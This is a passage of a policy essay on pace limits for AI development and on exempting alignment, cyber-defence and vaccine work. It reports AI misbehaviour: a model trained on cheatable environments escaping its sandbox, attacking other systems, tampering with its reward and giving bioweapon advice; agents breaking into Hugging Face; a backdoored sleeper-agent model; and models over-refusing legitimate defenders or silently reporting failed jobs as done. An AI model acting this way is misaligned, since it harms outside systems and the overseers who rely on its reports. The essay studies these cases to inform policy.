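In 2023 an opponent of a pause argued that it would cut alignment researchers off from the feedback they need, which comes from testing ideas on real models. A pause then would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and the critic thought their theoretical work did little to help align later systems. The critic also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable because, for example, training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful.

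Amodei agrees about 2023, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

One of Anthropic's own experiments supports him. The company deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which cheating earns reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe. Researchers can therefore produce dangerous behaviour in present models to study where it comes from and try out remedies.

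Some evidence also supports the critic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model built to work on one problem for a long time, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Nobody could have observed those failures before such a model existed. Methods that work on a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on one that can do entirely new things.

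#### Slowing down evenly or pausing

The weak assumption about *a* matters less than it seems if progress slows evenly. Suppose AI's contribution grows from 1 unit a year today to 5 just before the dangerous capability arrives, and still averages 3. A fourfold slowdown that exempts alignment work still gives 32 units, because researchers spend four times as long with each generation of models.

Pausing for six years and otherwise going at full speed also takes eight years in total, but the result depends on when the pause comes. A pause just before the dangerous capability gives 44 units, while one at the start gives 20 because researchers spend it working with weak models.

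In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the newsletter writer felipecalerof uses "critical window" for the period when AI-assisted alignment research achieves the most. A six-month pause well before the window only delays it, and may shorten it if AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, a danger Bostrom also lists. Nobody knows exactly when the window opens, so felipecalerof prefers a slowdown that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

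Supporters of restraint had much the same argument among themselves in 2026. One wanted to spread a year of progress like 2025's over five to ten years, so that nobody would have to choose the right moment to start or stop. A defender of pauses replied that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right date, and that governments can enforce a pause more easily than a slowdown. The defender added that developers could resume slowly if alignment research stalled for lack of better models. A third wanted to stop at each capability level until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the current models.

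Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also favours deciding at each stage whether to continue. He thinks time matters even if AI does nearly all the alignment work. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he regards automated alignment research as a main purpose of any slowdown. The rules would therefore have to give AI research agents computing power and access to capable enough models. A ban on all development might provide neither.

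Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment, would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, which would raise *h*. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, and he doubts that a ban could last for several decades.

He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure is his rough estimate of the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes, and the upper one is close to an average person's yearly chance of dying. He thinks the first few years of a well-run slowdown would easily achieve this. But no one has measured how much a year of alignment work lowers the risk.

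Without a limit, AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, but they can't safely release a model to find out whether it will do harm. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly because the harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment take longer. If better AI triples the speed of capability research and doubles *a*, the capability arrives in eight months and the total falls from 8 to 4.7.

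### Developers outside the limit

If the US alone slowed down, the most likely rivals would be in China. The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. An article on American slowdowns in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, discusses these estimates. Its author would add two months to that gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while.

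Chinese developers are this close to American companies partly because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data after its price has fallen, and copy techniques that others have proved. Drawing on work by the Institute for Progress, the author estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

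In the example, the leader would need two years at its normal speed. On those estimates, a rival that kept up its own speed would get there after about 2.6 years if it were seven months behind, or about 3.1 years if it were 13 or 14 months behind. Under the uniform fourfold limit, the US would need 4.6 years to do the 8 units of alignment work it would have done without slowing down. Only 4.5 to 5.5 units would be ready before the rival arrived.

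If alignment work is exempt, the total is 10 to 12.5 units when *a* stays constant. But if *a* grows with capability, as in the pause example, the rival arrives before the agents reach their most productive years, and the total is 6.8 to 8.7 units, about the same as with no limit. A unilateral American slowdown of this size would therefore be worth much only if alignment work were exempt and the model were already good at it.

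The ChinaTalk author is more optimistic, because if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and may slow down too. The author expects limits on computing power to shrink the American lead considerably without eliminating it. Delays in releasing finished models might even preserve the lead, since rivals would have to wait for something to copy. Copying may already be getting harder. Anthropic reports that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this.

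If that is right, the rival in the example takes longer than 3.1 years to arrive, perhaps much longer. But a Chinese developer that could no longer follow would have more reason to do its own research. The alignment work would also help only if the developer that arrives first uses it. Chen and colleagues have made that easier by publishing their agents' code and tests.

Under an international agreement, the rival would instead be a developer that refuses to take part and has much less computing power. Carlsmith estimates how soon such a developer could catch up with a leader that had stopped. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

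That brings the holdout only to where the leader stopped. In the example, the dangerous capability is another two years of normal progress away, and probably more for someone with so few chips. A holdout with 10% would therefore arrive after at least 4.2 years, when the uniform fourfold limit roughly breaks even. One with 1% would need at least 6.4 years, and the limit would then be better than no limit. Both could arrive later if fewer people worked on algorithms during a pause, or sooner if AI found improvements faster than people have.

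Rivals may also choose to slow down. Carlsmith imagines two countries that each see a 50% chance of human extinction if they build superintelligence first and a 60% chance if the other does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. Each country then has reason to rush only if it expects the other to. That makes an agreement easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by breaking it whatever the other does. The agreement works only if both governments believe the danger is real.

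### Safety work that stopped in the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the summer of 2026, and in both companies the stoppage included safety work.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its leading models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or reach the internet (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

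Safety research was not fully exempt. Many projects that used Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment projects. OpenAI did not say how long the projects waited. While the largest training run was on hold, the company carried out smaller runs and tests to learn how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

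Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the slowdown to a long-standing promise to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks is very little time for safety and alignment to catch up. In the worked example, delaying the dangerous capability by two weeks adds about 0.15 units of alignment work to the original 8 if all of that work continues, and 0.04 units if the AI-paced part stops too.

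Axios reported that in mid-August Anthropic held that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. But after its models entered real systems, it had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. These tests measure how well a model can hack, so the company had suspended one of its main ways of finding out whether a model was dangerous. The suspension does little harm if new models also wait for release, and more if staff are already using them.

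Other safety work continued during the break. Anthropic searched the records of recent tests for escapes and built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment. It also moved its riskiest tests to more isolated environments. By 31 August, both internal and outside evaluations were running again under stricter rules.

Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some still needed human review.

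## Limits aimed so that less defensive and safety work is slowed

A pace limit can apply to agents' actions, chips, training runs, the models researchers may use, or the research itself. Lawmakers choose among these before they write any exemption, and a good choice can make an exemption unnecessary. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to contain network intruders quickly would need an exemption from a law that limits every action of every agent, but not from one that limits only research inside the few companies that build the most capable models.

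### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means delaying technologies that raise a risk and bringing forward technologies that lower it. Bostrom set out the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) names three kinds of technology worth bringing forward. Safety technologies make the risky technology less harmful, as alignment methods do for AI models. Defensive technologies, such as tools that patch software, protect people from it. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. For example, a vaccine laboratory might use a program that only designs proteins instead of a general model.

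The main objection is that delay achieves nothing, because somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. Bostrom calls this the technological completion conjecture. According to *Differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the principle holds even if the conjecture is true, because it still matters when a technology arrives and who develops it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example that people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive epidemics in the New World.

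The principle also requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. With AI, the same tool often serves both attack and defense, as the open-source design tools did in the DNA screening study by Wittmann and colleagues. Delaying those tools for everyone would have helped less than giving them to the screening companies some months early.

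Sandberg also reviews past bans, including those on margarine and blinding lasers. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres, but running a copied model doesn't, so a limit on training would probably work better than a limit on agents. Bans also restrain researchers and businesses more than criminals.

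Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on speeding up protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for accelerating technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, better indoor air and more secure software. He was wary of leaving AI to a single powerful authority because it could itself become a danger.

The objection to Buterin is that the defences may come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect some AI-enabled technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers so strongly that defence is infeasible. They also expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured, even where defenders eventually win. The backlog of unfixed software flaws suggests that this period has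 begun. Buterin moved partway towards this view in 2025, when he discussed building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, a cut that could also shut down the hospital's agent.

### Reserving computing power for customers and safety research

The most detailed proposals for aiming a limit are in *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter. The proposals, which the group calls tentative, would apply to American frontier companies. Auditors with access much like an employee's would check compliance.

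As a stopgap, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Hospitals and vaccine laboratories could keep using the models, but alignment researchers inside the companies would have no chips for experiments.

The longer-term version requires each company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by the same amount as using another 5,000 chips for capability research.

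The network defender is a customer, so the 70% rule could make the hospital's service cheaper or faster. It could do the same for a criminal who rents a model, and both would get better models later. To keep companies from evading the rule, the group wants them to agree not to train on customer data. That would also stop a company from using records of real attacks on hospitals to train a better defensive model.

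A vaccine designer who uses an existing model benefits in the same way. But only running models for customers counts towards the 70%, so an AI company that wanted to train a new biology model would have to fit the work into the 5,000 chips. The rule would not apply to a university that trained one on its own machines.

Alignment researchers gain most, because the final rule reserves 25% of a company's computing power for their work. Companies may also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it once the arrangement produces safety results without too much capability progress. If customers were already using 70% of the company's 100,000 chips, it could meanwhile spend the remaining 25,000 on capability research, five times as many as under the final rule.

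#### Publication instead of a definition

A regulator would find it very hard to tell which of an AI company's experiments count as safety research, because the company knows far more about them and most research probably mixes safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check mainly that the company has published the work.

Suppose an experiment costs $10m and yields a training method worth $50m to a company that keeps it secret, but only $5m if every competitor has it too. The company gains $40m if it keeps the method secret and loses $5m if it has to publish. If it must publish, it has little reason to spend its safety chips on capability research.

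Mandatory publication makes some safety research less useful. A company won't want to test safety methods on its best production code if it must publish that code, so researchers may work with older or simpler systems whose results don't carry over. The proposal lets companies withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers can ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors see everything and make sure any capability progress gets published. A team that studies how a model conceals a break-in would probably need this permission often, since attackers can also read published results.

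The group considers another approach competitive, in which companies would keep their safety research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much it improved the company's models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This protects the production code but relies on auditors' judgment, which publication avoids.

### Older models for AI research

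Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could bar models from doing or assisting with AI research until nine months after they finish training. That is at least three times as long as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal.

The hospital could use a new model as soon as the developer released it. Developers would probably release models to the public before their own researchers could use them, so network defenders might get the newest model first. A vaccine designer could also use it to propose antigens. But if he asked it to improve the training code of his protein-design program, an auditor might call that AI research.

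The alignment researcher loses most, because her agents would be nine months old. The Institute for Progress estimates that the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, her agents could handle tasks about 40% as long as the newest model could, or about 20% as long if the doubling time were four months. The gap would narrow if the rule slowed progress. She could still study the newest model's behaviour, as long as an older one did the research work. The rule also benefits safety by postponing the time when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

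#### The case against carve-outs

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the nine-month rule, but it would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to game. These problems are the best argument for a uniform limit.

Auditors already have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. With a carve-out for safety research, they must also decide whether the research qualifies, and the company gains if they wrongly decide that it does. Simple rules also make corruption easier to detect. An official who ignores chips that a company has used for the wrong purpose is easier to catch than one who accepts a doubtful description of an experiment.

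An exemption can let through a good deal of capability research before it does more harm than good. In the earlier alignment calculation, a fourfold limit that exempts alignment work allows more of that work to be done in time than a uniform limit does, until about 43% of capability research escapes through the exemption. At 43%, the dangerous capability arrives after three and a half years instead of eight. Legislatures and security teams would then have four and a half fewer years to prepare, so they might want to close the exemption well before that much research escapes.

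Refusing exemptions does less harm when the limit is well aimed. A nine-month rule without exceptions that covers only AI research slows alignment researchers but mostly doesn't affect the hospital. Refusing exemptions does much more harm if a law covers all AI agents. The group also suggests a compromise for alignment, in which companies do all their safety research within the published share of their computing power. Auditors would then no longer have to separate safety research from other research.

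### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule would probably limit the risk itself. Several outside assessors would estimate the probability that each company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a maximum.

In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover, and a good cap lowers it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that is a risk of about 1% a month for each company. The group admits this is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

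A monthly cap on risk also has to be lower if development takes longer. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk a month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. Keeping the combined risk at 40% over three years would require a cap of about 0.5% a month per company.

Serving the hospital adds little to a company's risk of causing a takeover, so the hospital's agent could keep working at full speed. The same is true of vaccine design, unless the government also caps the risk of smaller catastrophes, as the group would like. A model that is good at designing vaccines might then use up much of the company's allowance, because it could also help someone design a pathogen.

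How a cap on assessed risk affects alignment researchers depends on how soon their work becomes useful. A company that invests in monitoring its models lowers its assessed risk and may then advance faster. If it catches a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, the cap gives it a reason to withdraw the model at once, whereas a chip quota would only slow the company down. But research that might matter in five years does little to lower this month's risk estimate, and the group worries that the cap wouldn't encourage enough of it.

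The risk cap is also better timed. Most of the delay from a fixed chip quota comes while models are still weak, whereas a risk cap slows companies more towards the end, when the danger is greater and AI is more useful for alignment. However, the cap depends on assessors who can quantify the risk of something that has never happened, and companies would press them to lower their estimates. An official could also use a harsh assessment to punish a company he disliked. The group therefore treats the cap as a long-term goal that needs more preparation than the other rules.

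### Moving resources to protective work

The Institute for Progress would also aim a limit at AI research, but only if a company crossed a threshold set in advance by a federal agency. The government would then encourage the company to move staff and computing power from the risky research to spreading existing AI more widely and to making AI safer or society more resilient. The institute doesn't think this is justified yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

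The institute proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power. A vaccine designer could benefit from more work on programs like AlphaFold, and alignment researchers could receive staff and chips. But more resources help only where they were scarce. About 28,000 software flaws already await review, so Patchlight would need to fund people to check findings as well as machines to produce them. The institute also proposes automatically translating old code into a safer language, which might help more because it removes whole classes of flaws at once.

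The institute points out that resilience may raise the threshold at which a slowdown is needed. If hospitals could repair serious flaws within days, a model that finds such flaws would be less dangerous. Defensive work would then partly replace the limit, and the government could let research continue for longer.

#### Specialist systems

Some supporters of a pause would stop only the development of AI that improves AI, such as automated AI research, chip design and training in long, open-ended tasks. Companies could move the money and chips to specialist systems for biology, mathematics or materials science, which might speed up those fields for some years. One supporter guesses that spending a frontier model's whole budget on biology would produce a model 10 to 100 times better at biology. Companies would also be less tempted to cheat on the pause, because they could still make money.

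This approach works very well for the vaccine designer but much less well for the others. An agent that defends a network for hours needs long training in code and planning, much like the training the pause would forbid. An alignment agent needs to be good at AI research. A biology model adds little to the risk of AI escaping human control, but if the target risk is an engineered pandemic, a very good one could be among the most dangerous systems a company could build.

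Such a limit is also hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need to know which data and practice tasks went into each large training run. A company might argue, perhaps correctly, that training in AI research also makes its model better at biology.

### What the MIRI draft treaty forgoes and permits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has published a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The US and China would lead it. They would set limits on training by the number of calculations, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. These are the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*:

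| Calculations used | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve, and only listed techniques are allowed | 10²⁴ would take those 16 chips about two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned unless the treaty's technical body grants a carve-out | DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ |
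| Above 10²³ to retrain an existing model | Banned | Would prevent large changes to models that people already have |

Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

Existing AI services could continue, so the hospital would keep its agent but wouldn't get a better one. Attackers would keep the open-weight models they already have, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible to take away. This might suit defenders, because if neither side's models improve, defenders have years to repair the flaws that those models can find. But if inspectors couldn't confirm what a data centre was doing, the operator would have to switch off its AI chips, and any hospital that relied on that data centre would lose its agent.

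The treaty permits and encourages research on drug discovery, and its technical body could let medical projects exceed the training limits, though either the US or China could veto an exemption. Vaccine designers might need one. EvolutionaryScale says it used more than 10²⁴ calculations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model it announced in 2024.

Under the treaty, small alignment experiments could continue unmonitored. On an H100, each half-hour training run in the study by Chen and colleagues would use about 1/5,000 of the computation allowed without approval. Researchers who wanted to try a new training method on a larger model would have to wait until the method was on the approved list. The treaty also restricts research that makes general models significantly more capable, which some alignment methods do as a side effect.

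Running research agents could be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty around training because it wasn't clear that the models of 2025 did enough AI research to matter. They warn that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control what existing models do, which is more invasive. Agents now run alignment experiments for days, so inspectors might have to examine that work too.

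Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry. They have little confidence in automated alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or not trustworthy enough to help. Slowing that research does little harm if they are right, but it may be the most harmful part of the treaty if they are wrong.

### Unequal delays on stock exchanges

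Stock exchanges have tried delays that apply to some traders and not others. The fastest traders can see a price change elsewhere and buy at an old price before the seller updates it. Exchanges have used "speed bumps" to try to protect buyers and sellers who post prices. These delays last a few thousandths of a second or less.

In 2019 the exchange operator Cboe proposed delaying some orders on its EDGA exchange by up to four milliseconds. The delay would apply to orders that would trade immediately against a posted price, but not to updates of posted prices. Even a pension fund with no speed advantage would have had to wait to trade against a posted price. The Securities and Exchange Commission rejected the plan in February 2020, finding that Cboe hadn't shown that the delay was tailored closely enough to fast traders or that the unequal treatment was fair.

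Six months later the SEC approved D-Limit, an order type proposed by another exchange, IEX. IEX already delayed everyone's incoming orders by 350 microseconds. When a published formula predicts that the price is about to move against a D-Limit order, the exchange changes the order's price before faster traders can trade against it. The formula makes this prediction during only a tiny part of the trading day, and all IEX members can use the order type. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the approval, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022.

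Cboe would have slowed a whole group because some of its members did harm. IEX delayed everyone equally and added protection at moments it identified with a published test. Lawmakers could copy IEX by giving all agents the same short delay and stopping an agent for review only when it shows a measurable warning sign, such as trying to enter another organisation's computers. That might have stopped OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face without making the hospital's engineer approve 120 steps.

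The comparison fails in three important ways. Every order on IEX passes through IEX's own computers, but a criminal can run an open-weight model without going through anyone else's. IEX could test its formula on huge numbers of past price changes, while nobody has records of AI disasters to test a warning sign on. A 350-microsecond delay is long enough for an exchange's computer to change a price, but a person needs at least minutes to understand what an agent is doing.

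## Exempting defence by task, purpose or setting

Even a well-aimed limit slows some protective work, and lawmakers who want to exempt that work have to describe it in terms an inspector can apply. For example, a law that requires a person to approve every action of an AI agent might exempt defensive work by task, purpose or setting.

| Wording | Example of a clause |
|---|---|
| Task | Agents may scan networks for flaws, install updates and test vaccines without approval. |
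| Purpose | Agents may act without approval when the work is meant to protect people or computer systems. |
| Setting | Agents may act without approval on systems the operator controls, if the operator can undo what they do. |

Four kinds of protective work make good tests, because each closely resembles something harmful.

1. A hospital's agent scans the hospital's own network for flaws. An intruder would begin with the same scan.
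2. A security researcher's agent writes a working exploit, a program that attacks through a flaw, because the maintainers doubt that the flaw is real.
3. A laboratory's agents redesign a virus so that it escapes a vaccine, then test whether an improved vaccine stops it.
4. An alignment group trains a model to deceive, to find out whether its methods can detect and remove the habit. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024, a model learned to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

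### Lists of tasks

An exemption that lists permitted tasks is the easiest to apply, because an inspector only has to know what the agent did, not why. Scanning is a sensible task to list. Criminals scan too, but the exemption gives them little because free tools have done this without AI for decades.

Exploit writing is harder to classify. If the list of exempt tasks includes it, every criminal who rents a compliant model can use the exemption, but if it doesn't, the researcher has to approve what may be hundreds of attempts. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes grading requests instead of sorting them into allowed and forbidden. Its five criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate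 users ask for it. Lawmakers could use such grades to draw up a list, which would probably include scanning but not exploit writing.

An exemption for "testing vaccines" would cover the second half of the virus work but perhaps not the redesign. A list of exempt tasks written a few years ago probably would not have included training a model to deceive. Such lists need updating, which can take years.

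### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states about which weapons and sensitive technologies need an export licence. In 2013 its members added controls on systems for building and operating "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take data or change how a program runs. The members agree on the wording of the controls, and each state's licensing office applies them.

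The Wassenaar export controls were aimed at surveillance products such as FinFisher, but Just Security warned that the wording did not clearly separate these from root kits (tools for hiding in a system), information about flaws, or programs that install updates. Symantec and FireEye complained that the wording covered ordinary security products, which also hook into a system and modify its code, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The control on technology would have covered the exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw exists.

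In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls. It withdrew the proposal after what Learn Export Compliance calls a deluge of comments, many warning that the rules would discourage legitimate research. The rules would have exempted published findings, but researchers usually discuss a flaw privately with the software's maker before they publish, and the exemption didn't cover those conversations.

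In December 2017 the members added exceptions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The first covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second covers exchanging information about an attack with the people dealing with it. One of the security researchers who took part in the talks wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting the internet's defences. The researcher Katie Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers doing either kind of work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

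The exceptions are narrow enough to be useful because they depend on who receives the exploit, which an official can check. A pace limit could copy them and let a researcher's agent send an exploit to the maintainers and work on the fix with them at full speed. The exceptions work less well before the exploit is finished, because nobody but the researcher can yet tell whether it will go to the maintainers or to a buyer.

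The correction took four years, and the American rules that adopted it took effect only in March 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security still had to publish *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) to explain how the rules treat disclosure and incident response. A four-year wait would be much worse under a pace limit, because what AI agents can do changes every few months.

### Protective purposes

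A purpose clause covers all four kinds of work, including experiments nobody has thought of yet. But an agent's actions rarely reveal why its operator wants them, so someone has to take the operator's word or investigate.

Suppose a company's AI service receives 1,000 requests a day for working exploits, 950 from researchers and 50 from criminals, and all of them say the exploits are for defence. If the company believes them all, 50 criminals get their exploits. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each request, the reviews take 250 hours a day, full-time work for more than 30 people. The researchers also have to wait for the reviews, so they still face part of the delay the exemption was meant to remove.

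#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the best-known law that separates defence from attack by purpose. A member country may keep dangerous germs and toxins only in kinds and amounts that it can justify for preventing disease, for protection or for another peaceful use. This has let vaccine research continue for fifty years. The convention doesn't list the permitted germs or set maximum amounts, and it has no inspectors, so each government judges its own programme. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

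The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then hid a huge weapons programme partly inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that also made real medicines. The medicines made the cover story believable, and because the convention had no inspections, other governments could do little more than voice suspicions. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

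Sincerely defensive work has caused disputes too. In September 2001 The New York Times reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could build one. It also planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified to overcome a vaccine, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials described all three projects as defensive. Critics replied that the convention's protective exception covers germs and toxins but not the devices for delivering them, and that the United States would have objected if a rival had built bomblets.

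The anthrax plan closely resembles the work on the redesigned virus. A purpose clause would allow both, but a foreign government that learned of a vaccine-resistant strain couldn't easily tell whether the strain was meant for testing a vaccine or for a weapon. A regulator would have the same difficulty telling why an AI company had a secret deceptive model.

#### Models that judge purpose

AI companies already try to apply something like a purpose exemption when they train models to help defenders and refuse attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 wrongly refused defenders. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers, so every request was legitimate.

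| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| User claimed to be authorised | 21.8% |
| No such claim | 11.6% |
| Attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation | 50.0% |
| Hardening a system (changing it so that it is harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
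| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused more often when users said they were authorised, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim to trick a model. When Campbell and colleagues reworded those requests to remove the claim, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because a model can't verify the claim itself, it would need some outside check on who the user is before it could reasonably rely on it.

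Banning fewer words would probably not solve the problem. A statistical test that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test based on the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83. So the models were probably reacting to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and defenders' requests often resemble harmful ones.

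The percentages are rough because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". When three of them read 200 of the responses, they counted 35% as refusals, while the search had counted 50%. They therefore treat their figures as upper limits. But their published agreement rate implies that the search missed 5 refusals in that sample as well as wrongly flagging 35 responses. Applying both error rates to all 2,390 responses still gives a total of about 12%.

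The comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because the list of phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful analysis of malware may well contain. So the search may have inflated the figures for malware and for requests with attack vocabulary.

The results also come from old models, but the problem has persisted. In July 2026, the safety filters on leading hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, though a single incident doesn't show how common such refusals now are.

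A wrong refusal does more harm when an agent makes the request. A student who is refused can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent may fail silently and report the job as done. Suppose a model decides which of the hospital's 120 containment steps qualify for a purpose exemption and wrongly rejects 12.2% of them. About 15 steps then wait for the engineer. At two minutes each, they take half an hour, about as long as an average criminal group needs to spread through a network.

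### Pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. After accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful in mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". This exemption was based on purpose, but it also required urgency and a written decision.

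The pause immediately stopped work to adapt the MERS virus to mice. The virus doesn't readily make mice ill, and researchers wanted an animal in which to test vaccines and drugs (KPBS, 2014). The rule covered the work because mice are mammals. Two months later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted all five MERS studies that used mice, along with two flu studies (KRCU, 2014).

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects about the funding pause for gain-of-function research, according to the U.S. Government's (2014) answers to researchers' questions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions. NIH's director said the other 11 were probably obsolete by the time the pause ended. The government had planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until NIH's *Notice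 Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Some vaccine research got exceptions fairly quickly, while the projects without one waited three times as long as planned.

The government's plan included calculating the risks and benefits of such research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose flu experiments had started the debate, told NPR that the result would still be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

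#### The 2026 policy

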